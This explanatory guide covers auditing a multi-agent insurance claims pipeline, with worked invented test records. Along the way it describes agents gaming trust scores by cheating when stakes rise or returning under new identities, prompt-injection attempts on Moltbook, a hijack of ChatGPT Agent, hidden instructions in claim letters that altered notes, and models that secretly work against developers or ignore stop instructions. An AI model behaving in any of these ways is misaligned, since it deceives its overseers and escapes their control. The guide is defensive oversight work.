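Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a package that vets parts supplied by other companies in three ways. It checks a digital signature, which shows who published a part and that nobody has altered it since. It verifies the part's manifest, the file that declares what the part contains and needs. It also limits what the part may do according to the level of trust assigned to it.

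These checks help against forgery, and the third limits the damage from a bad part. But a publisher can sign a harmful connector as easily as a safe one, and a connector that sorts email can declare the same read permission as one that copies the messages to a stranger. Someone would still have to inspect the code or run the part in a sandbox.

The toolkit also gives agents a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with their behaviour. Reid and colleagues describe two ways an agent can get around such scores. It can behave well on small transactions and then cheat when the stakes are highest, or return under a new identity after its reputation has suffered. A high score is therefore better evidence about the tasks an agent has already done than about larger ones.

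Material can also change after it has been vetted. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let people edit any post without logging in, so someone could turn text that had passed a check into an attack. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts to inject instructions there in 72 hours. Moltbook is not a marketplace, but connectors can also change after an inspection, so the insurer should ask the provider to pin each part to a fixed version and review every update.

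### What the contract promises and what software enforces

Reid and colleagues divide shared governance into two layers for systems in which no single company controls all the agents. The agreement layer covers the companies' obligations to each other, the conditions on how they configure their agents, how they settle disputes, and who is liable. The infrastructure layer is the technology through which the agents interact, and it can enforce some of those terms.

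The table applies this division to the triage agent. The time limits are only examples.

| Subject | What the contract should cover | What software should enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Which models, tools and subcontractors the provider may use | Reject any answer without an approved version label |
| Logs | The provider keeps the log of every run for a year and supplies one within two days | Both sides record the same claim number and sign their records |
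| Changes | 14 days' notice, during which the old version stays available | Send claims to staff if the version label changes unexpectedly |
| Incidents | A report within 24 hours, and a response plan agreed in advance | Cut off the agent's access when an alarm goes off |
| Liability and disputes | Who pays for which errors, and which records count as evidence | Keep a log that neither side can alter unnoticed |

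Each company signs the record of what its own agents did with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can verify. The signature commits the company to its account, so it could not quietly rewrite its log after a dispute begins. Reid and colleagues point out that the signature does not prove that the action happened. To match their logs, two companies also need a shared way to identify each agent and the organisation behind it.

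A version label has a similar weakness. The provider's software attaches it, so the insurer can use it to detect unannounced changes only if the provider has labelled them honestly. The weekly test claims give the insurer an independent check, at least for large changes.

Notice is only useful if the insurer has time to act on it. If its full set of tests takes four days and repairs usually take another week, 14 days' notice is enough but 48 hours is not. A provider will reasonably object that it cannot leave a security hole open for two weeks. The contract could let the provider install urgent fixes at once if it tells the insurer the same day, and the insurer could then have staff check every triage decision until it finishes testing.

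The insurer should also compare the limit on the supplier's liability with a plausible loss. Suppose the contract caps liability at a year's fees, which are $60,000. A faulty update then sends 2,000 urgent claims to the back of the queue, and each delay costs the insurer $50 in extra repairs and complaints. The total loss would be $100,000, and the insurer would bear at least $40,000 of it.

Both companies should write down what their terms mean. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can use the same field name differently, even with a fixed form. If "urgent" means "today" to the insurer and "this week" to the provider, each company could pass its own tests while claimants with flooded kitchens wait five days.

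They also recommend joint tests in a shared environment, with results that both companies can see. If the provider refuses, the insurer can build a stand-in for the triage agent and test the other three agents against it. This shows how those agents handle bad answers, but it is weaker evidence than a joint test about the real handoff.

### What to ask for, and what the provider may reply

Microsoft recommends that every action by an agent should lead back to a particular model version, prompt version, policy configuration and human owner. For a rented agent, that is a sensible minimum. Before release, the insurer should ask for:

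- the model versions, prompt version and settings now in use, and the person responsible for them;
- a list of tools, subcontracted agents and outside services, with the data that each receives;
- dated test results for the current version, including the failures;
- a summary of attacks on the agent, with the number tried, the number that worked and what the provider fixed;
- full logs of some of the insurer's own test claims, chosen by the insurer;
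- a history of changes and incidents over the past year;
- a test copy that runs the same version as the live agent.

The provider may reasonably object to showing its prompt, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, because a customer who read it might build a copy. A fingerprint addresses most of this concern because the text stays secret. Reid and colleagues describe a more general version of the idea, in which an agent proves a claim such as "sufficient funds" without disclosing the account balance. Neither method shows whether the prompt is any good. Somebody has to read it to judge that, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement and on the provider's premises.

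A provider can reasonably withhold some details for security, but not all of them. A full report of successful attacks could teach an attacker how to repeat them, and Staufer and colleagues accept that even a list of safety gaps could point attackers to weak systems. Microsoft's cloud red teaming offers a compromise by removing the harmful inputs from its results while still reporting how the agent performed. The insurer usually needs only the type of attack, the success rate and the date of the repair. If a weakness has not been fixed, though, the provider has to explain enough for the insurer to protect itself.

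The strongest objection to these checks is their expense. Reid and colleagues note that testing systems of several agents can become prohibitively expensive, because the number of possible situations grows quickly and each needs repeated runs. If 150 customers each demanded 40 hours of the provider's time a year, the provider would spend 6,000 hours. One thorough 300-hour test, plus 5 hours of questions from each customer, would take 1,050 hours. Customers should accept a shared report on the agent itself and pay for their own tests of how it works with their data and their other agents.

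How much a refusal matters depends on what the insurer lets the agent do. The triage agent only receives four fields and returns three, so the insurer could probably release it without seeing its prompt, provided the insurer has version labels, notice of changes and results from its own tests. If the same provider offered an agent that sets the amount of each payment, the insurer should not release it on those terms.

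## Who performs the audits and how independent they are

The people who can see the most of a system usually work for the company that gains from its release. The triage provider's engineers, for example, know more about their agent than any auditor the insurer could hire, but they also want to keep selling it. The table lists seven kinds of auditor and the usual arrangement for each, though contracts and laws can change these arrangements.

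| Auditor | What it can see | Who pays | What it can publish | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building team | Everything it built | Its employer | What its employer approves | Yes, unless a manager overrules it |
| Separate internal team | Everything, if management tells staff to cooperate | Its employer | What its employer approves | Only if management gives it that power |
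| Customer | What the contract allows | The customer | Usually nothing, because of confidentiality terms | It can refuse to use the agent |
| Paid testing firm | What the client shows it, for a set number of hours | Usually the company it tests | What the client approves | No |
| Certifier | The evidence that the standard requires | The company that wants the certificate | The certificate, sometimes with a summary | It can withhold the certificate |
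| Nonprofit evaluator | What it negotiates | Mostly donors | Its own report, minus redactions | No |
| Government institute | What the company offers or a law requires | Taxpayers | What the agreement or law allows | Only if a law gives it that power |

### Teams inside the company

Builders know where to look for faults and can act on them at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole trajectories, and then restored limited access. An outside firm hired for two weeks might have finished testing before the failures appeared.

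But internal knowledge helps only if it reaches someone with the authority and the will to act on it. The early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed a day later, did not reach such a person.

A separate internal body can have that authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the company's nonprofit foundation, has delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee used its powers.

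The insurer's internal auditors should report to the board's risk committee rather than to the head of claims, who may have promised a launch date. They also need written authority to hold a release and a record of every time someone overrules them.

### Customers, testing firms and Singapore's pilot

A customer has good reason to look for faults in an agent it is about to depend on, which makes the insurer a fairly strict auditor of the triage provider. It may be more lenient when auditing the whole pipeline, especially if managers have already counted the savings in next year's budget.

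A paid testing firm has no stake in those savings, although it may want the client to hire it again. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025, tried this arrangement by pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) lists applications including an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for summarising medical reports, an assistant for money-laundering investigations, and a fact-checker that uses an agentic workflow.

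The pilot tested whole applications because most other work on AI testing dealt with the underlying models. AI Verify Foundation points out that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where something can fail.

According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, human experts were essential at every stage of the testing, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. For the insurer, a testing firm could write 500 awkward claims, but an experienced claims handler would have to decide the correct payment for each. In the later audit of CDL's chatbot, the client's staff supplied about a sixth of the hours, so an insurer that budgets only for the tester's fee will underestimate the total cost.

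The pilot is weaker evidence about audits before release, because almost all the applications were already in production, mostly with people checking their work. Some of the pairs had also chosen each other, and one of the pilot's aims was to lay the foundations of a viable assurance market. The pilot shows that outside firms can test real applications with their owners' help, but not that they find more faults than an internal team would.

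### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents. The standard has six parts (data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society). It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for certification help. Those numbers may be out of date because AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

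The AIUC-1 controls include keeping logs for investigating incidents, telling users when they are dealing with an AI system, and documenting guardrails against its use in cyberattacks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may get the certificate in five to ten weeks.

Sensiba, another firm that sells these audits, explains that the process begins by defining the product or agent that the certificate will cover. An accredited auditor then reviews policies, processes and operational controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers this review. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of simulated attacks. The review of controls takes place once a year and the technical tests at least every quarter. A provider that updates its agent weekly could release 13 versions between quarterly tests.

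AIUC's argument for tying certificates to insurance is partly historical. Fortune (2025) recounts how UL, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry, and how car insurers created crash-test standards. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," AIUC's Rune Kvist told the magazine. The comparison supports independent testing, but unlike a new car, an agent may no longer match the version that was tested, because it can change overnight.

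Insurance could also give the tester a reason to be strict. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC co-founder and a guest from the audit firm Schellman, argues that a tester whose results support insurance through Lloyd's of London loses money when it misses faults.

Zeltser is more sceptical. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible, so it earns more when more companies pass. The company seeking certification also chooses its own auditor. Zeltser points out that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports, a common type of security audit.

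Which of these incentives is stronger depends largely on who pays when a certified agent fails. Lax testing will cost AIUC more if it bears much of the loss itself than if other underwriters bear most of it. Even an insurer with a lot at stake cares mainly about losses that its policy covers. If the assessment agent underpays 200 claimants by $50 each and none of them notices, nobody makes a claim on the policy, and the insurance gives no one a reason to look for the fault.

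Companies seeking the certificate also have some say in which tools, data flows and uses it covers. If the triage provider presents one, the insurer should check that it names the triage agent, includes the tools the agent now uses, and covers work with another company's agents.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers of advanced models began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. These arrangements cover the companies' models and how the companies train, test and use them, but not the pipelines that customers build with those models.

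On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member team from the nonprofit METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

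Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

The evaluators are also funded differently. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays for the work of another evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture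 each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

METR's reports show how much redactions can matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe much of what was missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

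OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
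| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, a team about as large as METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

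Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also let the company ask them to delay publishing their findings to allow time to fix problems. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a customer could release a product built on the model before learning about the problem.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week assessment in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

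Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

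In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over who may take part and whom they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms for Apollo and Transluce support much of this criticism.

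Even with better access, auditors would need enough time and staff to read the material. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a whole AI laboratory, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners.

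The evaluators' main power is to publish, and none of them can stop a release. Transluce may come closest to being able to, because its full, unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose questions have already delayed a model.

### Government institutes

A government institute may depend on the company for access to its systems, even though it doesn't depend on the company for money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests OpenAI's systems under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

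CAISI tested an agent together with the software around it, which is closer to what the insurer needs than a study of a model's training. The insurer still cannot count on a government institute to test a claims pipeline, but it can ask the triage provider whether an evaluator or institute has published anything about the model behind the agent, and how the provider responded. For example, if METR reports that a model tends to ignore stop instructions, the provider should show that its software can stop the agent.

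### What outsiders add and what they cost

Many companies seem to rely on weaker checks than these. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* describes businesses that often judge AI systems by benchmark results, suppliers' documents and small pilots before a wider rollout. It gives no figure for how many do so.

An outside auditor can notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares, and doesn't have to tell its own manager that the launch must wait. Its findings carry more weight with regulators and customers. But it starts with less knowledge of the system and costs more each time. Knovel spent about 240 hours on CDL's chatbot. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, an audit of that size would cost $48,000, and repeating it after monthly changes would cost $576,000 a year. An internal team could rerun existing tests overnight.

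The insurer could therefore hire a firm once a year to design 500 test claims, and the insurer's own team could rerun 400 of them after every change. The firm would keep the other 100 secret, because builders who see the same tests each month may adjust the pipeline until it passes them. If the pipeline later handles 98% of the shared claims correctly but only 90% of equally difficult secret ones, the builders have probably fitted it to the tests.

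The following table assigns each check to the party with the most relevant knowledge, and the review of that check to someone with less reason to want the system to pass.

| Check | Who should do it | Who should review it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of agents, tools and permissions | Building team, from the live settings | Separate internal team |
| Search of the code for flaws | Building team | Paid security firm, before the first release |
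| Test runs on ordinary claims | Separate internal team, with claims handlers deciding the right answers | Paid testing firm, using its secret claims |
| Injected faults and stop tests | Building team | Separate internal team, which adds faults that the builders do not expect |
| Hostile attacks | Paid testing firm | Separate internal team, which repeats them after repairs |
| Test of the managers who approve payments | Separate internal team | The board's risk committee |
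| Prompt, tools and logs of the rented agent | The provider | One outside auditor acting for all its customers |
| Handoffs to and from the provider | The insurer and the provider together | Separate internal team |
| The provider's policies and security processes | Certifier | The insurer, which checks what the certificate covers |
| The underlying model | Its developer | Nonprofit evaluator or government institute |
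| Decision to release | A named executive outside the building team | The board's risk committee |

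## An audit record filled in for a four-agent claims pipeline

The executive who approves a release usually has not watched the tests, so they have to rely on the audit record. If the entry for the payment agent is just a tick, the executive cannot tell whether someone ran 300 claims or glanced at a settings page. Published templates differ mainly in how much evidence the auditor has to write down.

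### Published templates

One of the most detailed formats is in NIST's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), which breaks each requirement into statements that an assessor can check. For a rule about powerful accounts, the organisation first defines who may have one, and the assessor then determines whether anyone else does. Ross and Pillitteri adapted the format from NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive federal information.

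The assessor can examine documents and settings, interview the people responsible, or test a safeguard and compare the actual result with the expected one. For the payment agent, that could mean reading the bank's list of account rights, asking the finance manager who granted them, and trying to pay an unregistered account. The format lets the assessor decide how much evidence to collect.

A finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", which includes cases where the assessor could not get enough information. This rule suits the rented triage agent, because missing evidence can never count as a pass. But it gives proven faults and missing evidence the same label. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, separate confirmed findings from unknowns. Their prototype auditor, built on a language model, classified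 all six test scenarios as expected. They wrote the scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the categories are workable but does not measure how often the prototype would be right about real agents.

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework relies more on written reasons. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) suggests simple forms on which developers declare what a system can do, which risks follow and which controls they have added. A central team then validates the forms.

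GovTech's *For AI Developers* fills in such an assessment for a fact-checking system with six agents. The team scored 35 risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5, and kept the six that scored above 9. The risk that early mistakes spread to later agents scored only 6, so the team dropped it. Yet the team also listed false information spreading through later steps as one of the three main risks that remained after adding controls. The assessment contains no test results to show which judgement was right. Planting a false statement at the start of the pipeline and tracking it through the later steps would have helped.

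The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, also from Singapore, lists the documents that would show the work was done for each process, followed by boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" and space for details. A "Yes" means that the company completed the check, but a reader has to open the documents to learn how well the system did.

In November, Trent (2026), in *A Minimal Production Checklist for Multi-Agent Systems*, published six points to confirm before release:

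- each agent has its own identity;
- the logs show which agent called which;
- agents that work together do not gain each other's permissions;
- the system limits both running time and the number of handoffs;
- a person can reconstruct every decision;
- sensitive actions need approval or a prominent alert.

These are good points, and the insurer could turn each into a test, but the checklist has no space for evidence. Trent writes that these controls have prevented most incidents of this kind, but gives no data. *SAFEGUARD.md*, a longer checklist, requires tests of emergency stops and other fallbacks. Its log records which tests passed and who approved the release, but not how many times each test ran.

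*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes furthest in preserving evidence. Its "Audit Package" contains the rules applied, a description of the system, a list of the evidence, the test results, the decision, and a fingerprint of every part. An outsider can recompute the fingerprints to check that nobody has altered the files. A matching fingerprint does not show that the original test was any good, so the paper's conclusion that this check removes the need to trust the vendor is too strong.

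| Template | Evidence or tick | Worth copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Pillitteri | Evidence | Examining, interviewing and testing |
| Levy and Berger | Evidence | "Unknown" as a separate result |
| *AI Deployment Authorisation* | Evidence | Fingerprints of the files |
| GovTech | Written reasons | A list of the risks that remain |
| *AI Verify Testing Framework* | Documents and a tick | The evidence required, beside each check |
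| Trent | Tick | Limits on time and handoffs |
| *SAFEGUARD.md* | Tick | The name of the person who approves |

### One template for every step

The insurer can combine these parts into a form with 13 fields. The right-hand column below shows the form filled in for the ordinary test runs. All names, dates and figures in the insurer's record are invented.

| Field | What to write | Entry for the ordinary runs (invented) |
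| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Something the evidence can answer | Does the pipeline pay the right amount to the right account? |
| Exact version | Models, prompts, tools and settings, with fingerprints | Release candidate 7, with triage version 41 |
| Evidence source | Records that the agents cannot edit | The simulated bank's log, and copies of the claims database from before and after |
| Procedure | Instructions that another auditor could repeat | Run each claim once and compare the payment with the claims handlers' answer |
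| Sample size | How many cases, and how the auditor chose them | 300 of last year's claims, drawn at random |
| Pass criterion | The result required, with the date of that decision | No payment to the wrong account or more than $10 off |
| Result | What happened, including earlier attempts | 3 wrong payments |
| Severity | The harm if the fault reached customers | 4 out of 5 |
| Auditor | Who did the work, and for whom | The insurer's internal audit team |
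| Owner | The person who has to fix faults and answers for the remaining risk | Head of claims |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong | Up to 2.6% of payments wrong |
| Decision | Pass, fail or pass with conditions, and who decided | Fail: fix and retest (chief risk officer) |
| End of validity | A date, and the events that end it sooner | 30 June 2027, or any new model, prompt, tool or triage version |

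The version field needs more than the model's name. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends versioning prompts, tool definitions and safety rules, and recording who changed each one and when. If the payment agent's limit rises from $5,000 to $50,000 the day after the test, the record should show clearly that the result covers only the old limit.

For the evidence source, the insurer can follow HarnessAudit, which copies the state of the environment before and after each run (*Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, 2026). Comparing the two copies would reveal a change to a claim even if the change was missing from the log.

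Before the first run, the auditor should fill in every field down to the pass criterion and name the auditor and owner. If someone outside the building team kept a fingerprint of this half-finished form, it would show whether anyone had relaxed the criterion after seeing the results. The criterion also has to define an error. Without the $10 margin in the example, two reviewers could disagree about whether a rounding difference is a wrong payment.

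Severity can be rated on the five-point impact scale in GovTech's *For Governance Teams*. A loss under $10,000 scores 2, one of up to $100,000 scores 3, and one of up to $1 million scores 4. Harm to people and breaches of the law can also raise the score. The scale has no set period for counting losses, so the insurer has to choose one, such as a month at full volume.

GovTech suggests that cautious organisations, including those in finance, act on every risk with an impact of 4 or more, however unlikely. This is safer for the insurer than the fact-checking team's rule, which multiplies impact by likelihood. Under that rule, a severe but unlikely fault, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 2, would score 8 and be excluded.

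The decision field should record what the approval covers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends recording who authorised the release, its scope, any conditions or waivers, and the limits known at the time. Without a recorded scope, an approval for motor claims under $5,000 could later be taken to cover house-fire claims.

### From an acceptable error rate to a sample size

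The insurer plans to start with 1,000 claims in the first month and will accept at most 10 wrong payments, or 1%. It needs 3/0.01 = 300 clean runs by the 3/*n* bound. The exact formula, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.01), gives 299 after rounding up.

At full volume, showing that the pipeline meets the same limit of 10 wrong payments a month would take 3,000 clean runs. Claims handlers would spend 500 hours working out the right answers, at ten minutes per claim. Staff could instead check every payment in the first month and count those claims towards the 3,000, as long as the pipeline stays the same and the early claims resemble the later ones.

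Requiring zero errors also rejects many good pipelines. A pipeline with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 runs. The insurer could instead allow up to one error in 475 runs. That gives the same 1% bound, and the good pipeline would pass about 92% of the time. But the insurer has to choose this rule before testing. Running another 175 claims because the first 300 contained an error would weaken the test.

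The 3/*n* rule does not suit every step. Ordinary software that checks a form does the same thing each time, so one test for each of its checks is usually enough. If the insurer's three agents have 23 permissions, the auditor can check all 23. The 3/*n* rule also does not apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs.

### The eight steps

The auditor fills in this part before testing (invented figures):

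| Step | Question | Evidence and procedure | Sample | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory and permissions | Does any agent have access that its task does not need? | Compare live settings and the bank's account list with each task, then try forbidden actions | All 23 permissions of the insurer's three agents | No unneeded access |
| 2. Handoff format | Does software reject every malformed message? | Send one message that breaks each rule and one that obeys it, then read the software's log | All 45 rules | 45 rejected, 45 accepted |
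| 3. Data separation | Can one customer's data reach another's claim? | Request other customers' policies; put a code word in each file and search the logs | 40 requests and 300 runs | No data crosses |
| 4. Ordinary runs | Does the pipeline pay correctly? | Compare the simulated bank's log with the handlers' answers | 300 old claims | No wrong payments |
| 5. Injected faults | Does the pipeline stop when the policy database fails? | Make the database return nothing or an expired policy, then read the bank log | 100 claims | At most 4 wrong payments |
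| 6. Hostile documents | Can a claimant's letter change an amount? | Hide instructions in letters and compare the assessment records | 120 letters | No amount changes |
| 7. Stopping and human review | Do stops work, and do reviewers catch faults? | Read the tool logs after each stop; plant claims in the approval queue | 20 stops, 100 faulty claims, 100 good claims | No new action after 10 seconds; at least 70 faulty claims caught; at most 5 good ones rejected |
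| 8. Provider's evidence | Does the insurer know enough about the triage agent? | Compare the provider's documents with logs of the insurer's test claims | All 7 items requested | Every item supplied, or a control for each gap |

After testing, the auditor adds the results (invented figures):

| Step | Result | Severity | Remaining risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory and permissions | No unneeded access | 4 | The triage agent's own tools are unknown | Pass |
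| 2. Handoff format | 45 rejected, 45 accepted | 3 | Entries in the right format can still be wrong | Pass |
| 3. Data separation | No data crossed | 4 | A reworded leak would not contain the code word | Pass |
| 4. Ordinary runs | 3 wrong payments | 4 | Up to 2.6% of payments wrong | Fail: fix and retest |
| 5. Injected faults | 2 wrong payments, both on expired policies | 2 | Other faults may get through more often | Pass |
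| 6. Hostile documents | No amount changed, but 7 letters altered the notes | 4 | New kinds of attack | Pass |
| 7. Stopping and human review | Slowest stop took 6 seconds; 78 faulty claims caught; 3 good ones rejected | 3 | Reviewers miss about a fifth of faults | Pass |
| 8. Provider's evidence | 5 of 7 items supplied | 4 | Results of attacks on the agent are unknown | Pass with conditions |

The remaining fields, whose values are also invented, show who did the work and when each result expires. Every result expires by 30 June 2027.

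| Step | Version covered | Auditor | Owner | Ends earlier if there is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory and permissions | Settings of candidate 7 | Building team, with a review by internal audit | Head of claims technology | A new tool, permission or login |
| 2. Handoff format | Message forms of candidate 7 | Internal audit and the provider | Head of claims technology | A new field or agent |
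| 3. Data separation | Whole of candidate 7 | Internal audit | Data protection officer | A new model, prompt or data source |
| 4. Ordinary runs | Whole of candidate 7 | Internal audit | Head of claims | A new model, prompt, tool or triage version |
| 5. Injected faults | Whole of candidate 7 | Building team, with faults added by internal audit | Head of claims technology | A new model, prompt, tool or triage version |
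| 6. Hostile documents | Whole of candidate 7 | Paid testing firm | Head of security | A new model, prompt or type of document |
| 7. Stopping and human review | Harness and review screen | Internal audit | Head of claims | A new screen or a faster queue |
| 8. Provider's evidence | Triage version 41 | Internal audit | Supplier manager | A new version or subcontractor |

In the data separation step, the database refused all 40 requests for another customer's policy. This is stronger evidence for a pass than 300 clean runs, which would still allow a leak in up to 1% of claims. That would be 100 claims a month, which is far too many. The insurer should also inspect the database rule that blocked these requests and make sure the agents have no other route to the data.

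The criterion for injected faults is looser because such faults should be rare in real use. Four wrong payments in 100 would put the upper bound on the wrong-payment rate just below 10%. If the policy database failed on ten claims a month, at most about one would lead to a wrong payment.

The seven altered notes in the hostile documents step show that an agent followed a stranger's instructions, even though no amount changed. The payment agent cannot read the notes, so those letters could not directly affect payments. If a later version gives the payment agent access to the notes, the pass is no longer valid.

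The provider did not supply a summary of attacks on its agent or a test copy. Under NIST's rule, the finding would be "other than satisfied". The insurer can still use the agent with conditions, because the two exchange only a few fixed fields. The conditions include that staff see every injury claim and that the insurer runs its own attacks on the agent with the provider's permission.

### The step that failed

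In two of the three wrong payments, the claimant had reported two incidents on one form. The policy deducts $250 for each incident, but the assessment agent deducted it only once, so each payment was $250 too high. In the third case, the intake agent read $1,480 on an invoice as $4,180. The claimant was overpaid by $2,700, and no manager checked the amount because it was below the $5,000 threshold for review.

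With three errors in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 2.6%, or 26 wrong payments in the first 1,000 claims. The overpayments total $3,200. At the same rate, the insurer would lose about $107,000 a month at full volume, so the severity is 4. It would lose about $10,700 in the smaller first month, which scores 3. These loss estimates are rough because one misread invoice accounts for most of the $3,200.

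The insurer could fix the faults and retest. Software can make the deduction for each incident and send a claim to a person when the invoice and the claim form show different amounts. The retest needs 300 new claims because the builders have seen the old ones, but the auditor should rerun the old claims too.

The record has to include every test attempt. A pipeline with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without an error. If the insurer makes five ineffective repairs and retests after each one, the pipeline has about a 22% chance of passing at least one retest. An executive who saw only the final, error-free test would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

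Alternatively, the insurer could limit the first month to 500 claims of at most $500 each and have a person approve every payment. At the upper bound, 13 payments would be wrong and cost at most $6,500, which lowers the severity to 2. Reviewers caught 78 of 100 planted faults, so their true catch rate could be as low as 69%. At that rate, about four of the 13 wrong payments would get through and cost at most $2,000. More could get through if small claims go wrong more often than others, or if a missed deduction is harder to notice than the planted faults.

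Software has to enforce the cap. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, does this for a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues an authorisation that includes a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside the authorisation and logs the attempt. The insurer could set a limit on the daily total as well as its $500 cap, so that many small mistakes cannot add up to a large loss.

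Human approval can also be stricter, as in GovTech's example for a financial services firm, where two people approve every transaction. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves 200 payments in a row at five seconds each, the approvals probably don't protect anyone.

The test still counts as failed after a limited release, so the record should list the result as "fail, released with conditions", along with the conditions and the name of the person who accepted them. Some failures should block even a limited release. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* separates fundamental controls, which nobody may waive, from standard controls, which a team may adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. The insurer could treat data separation and the check on the recipient's account as fundamental controls.

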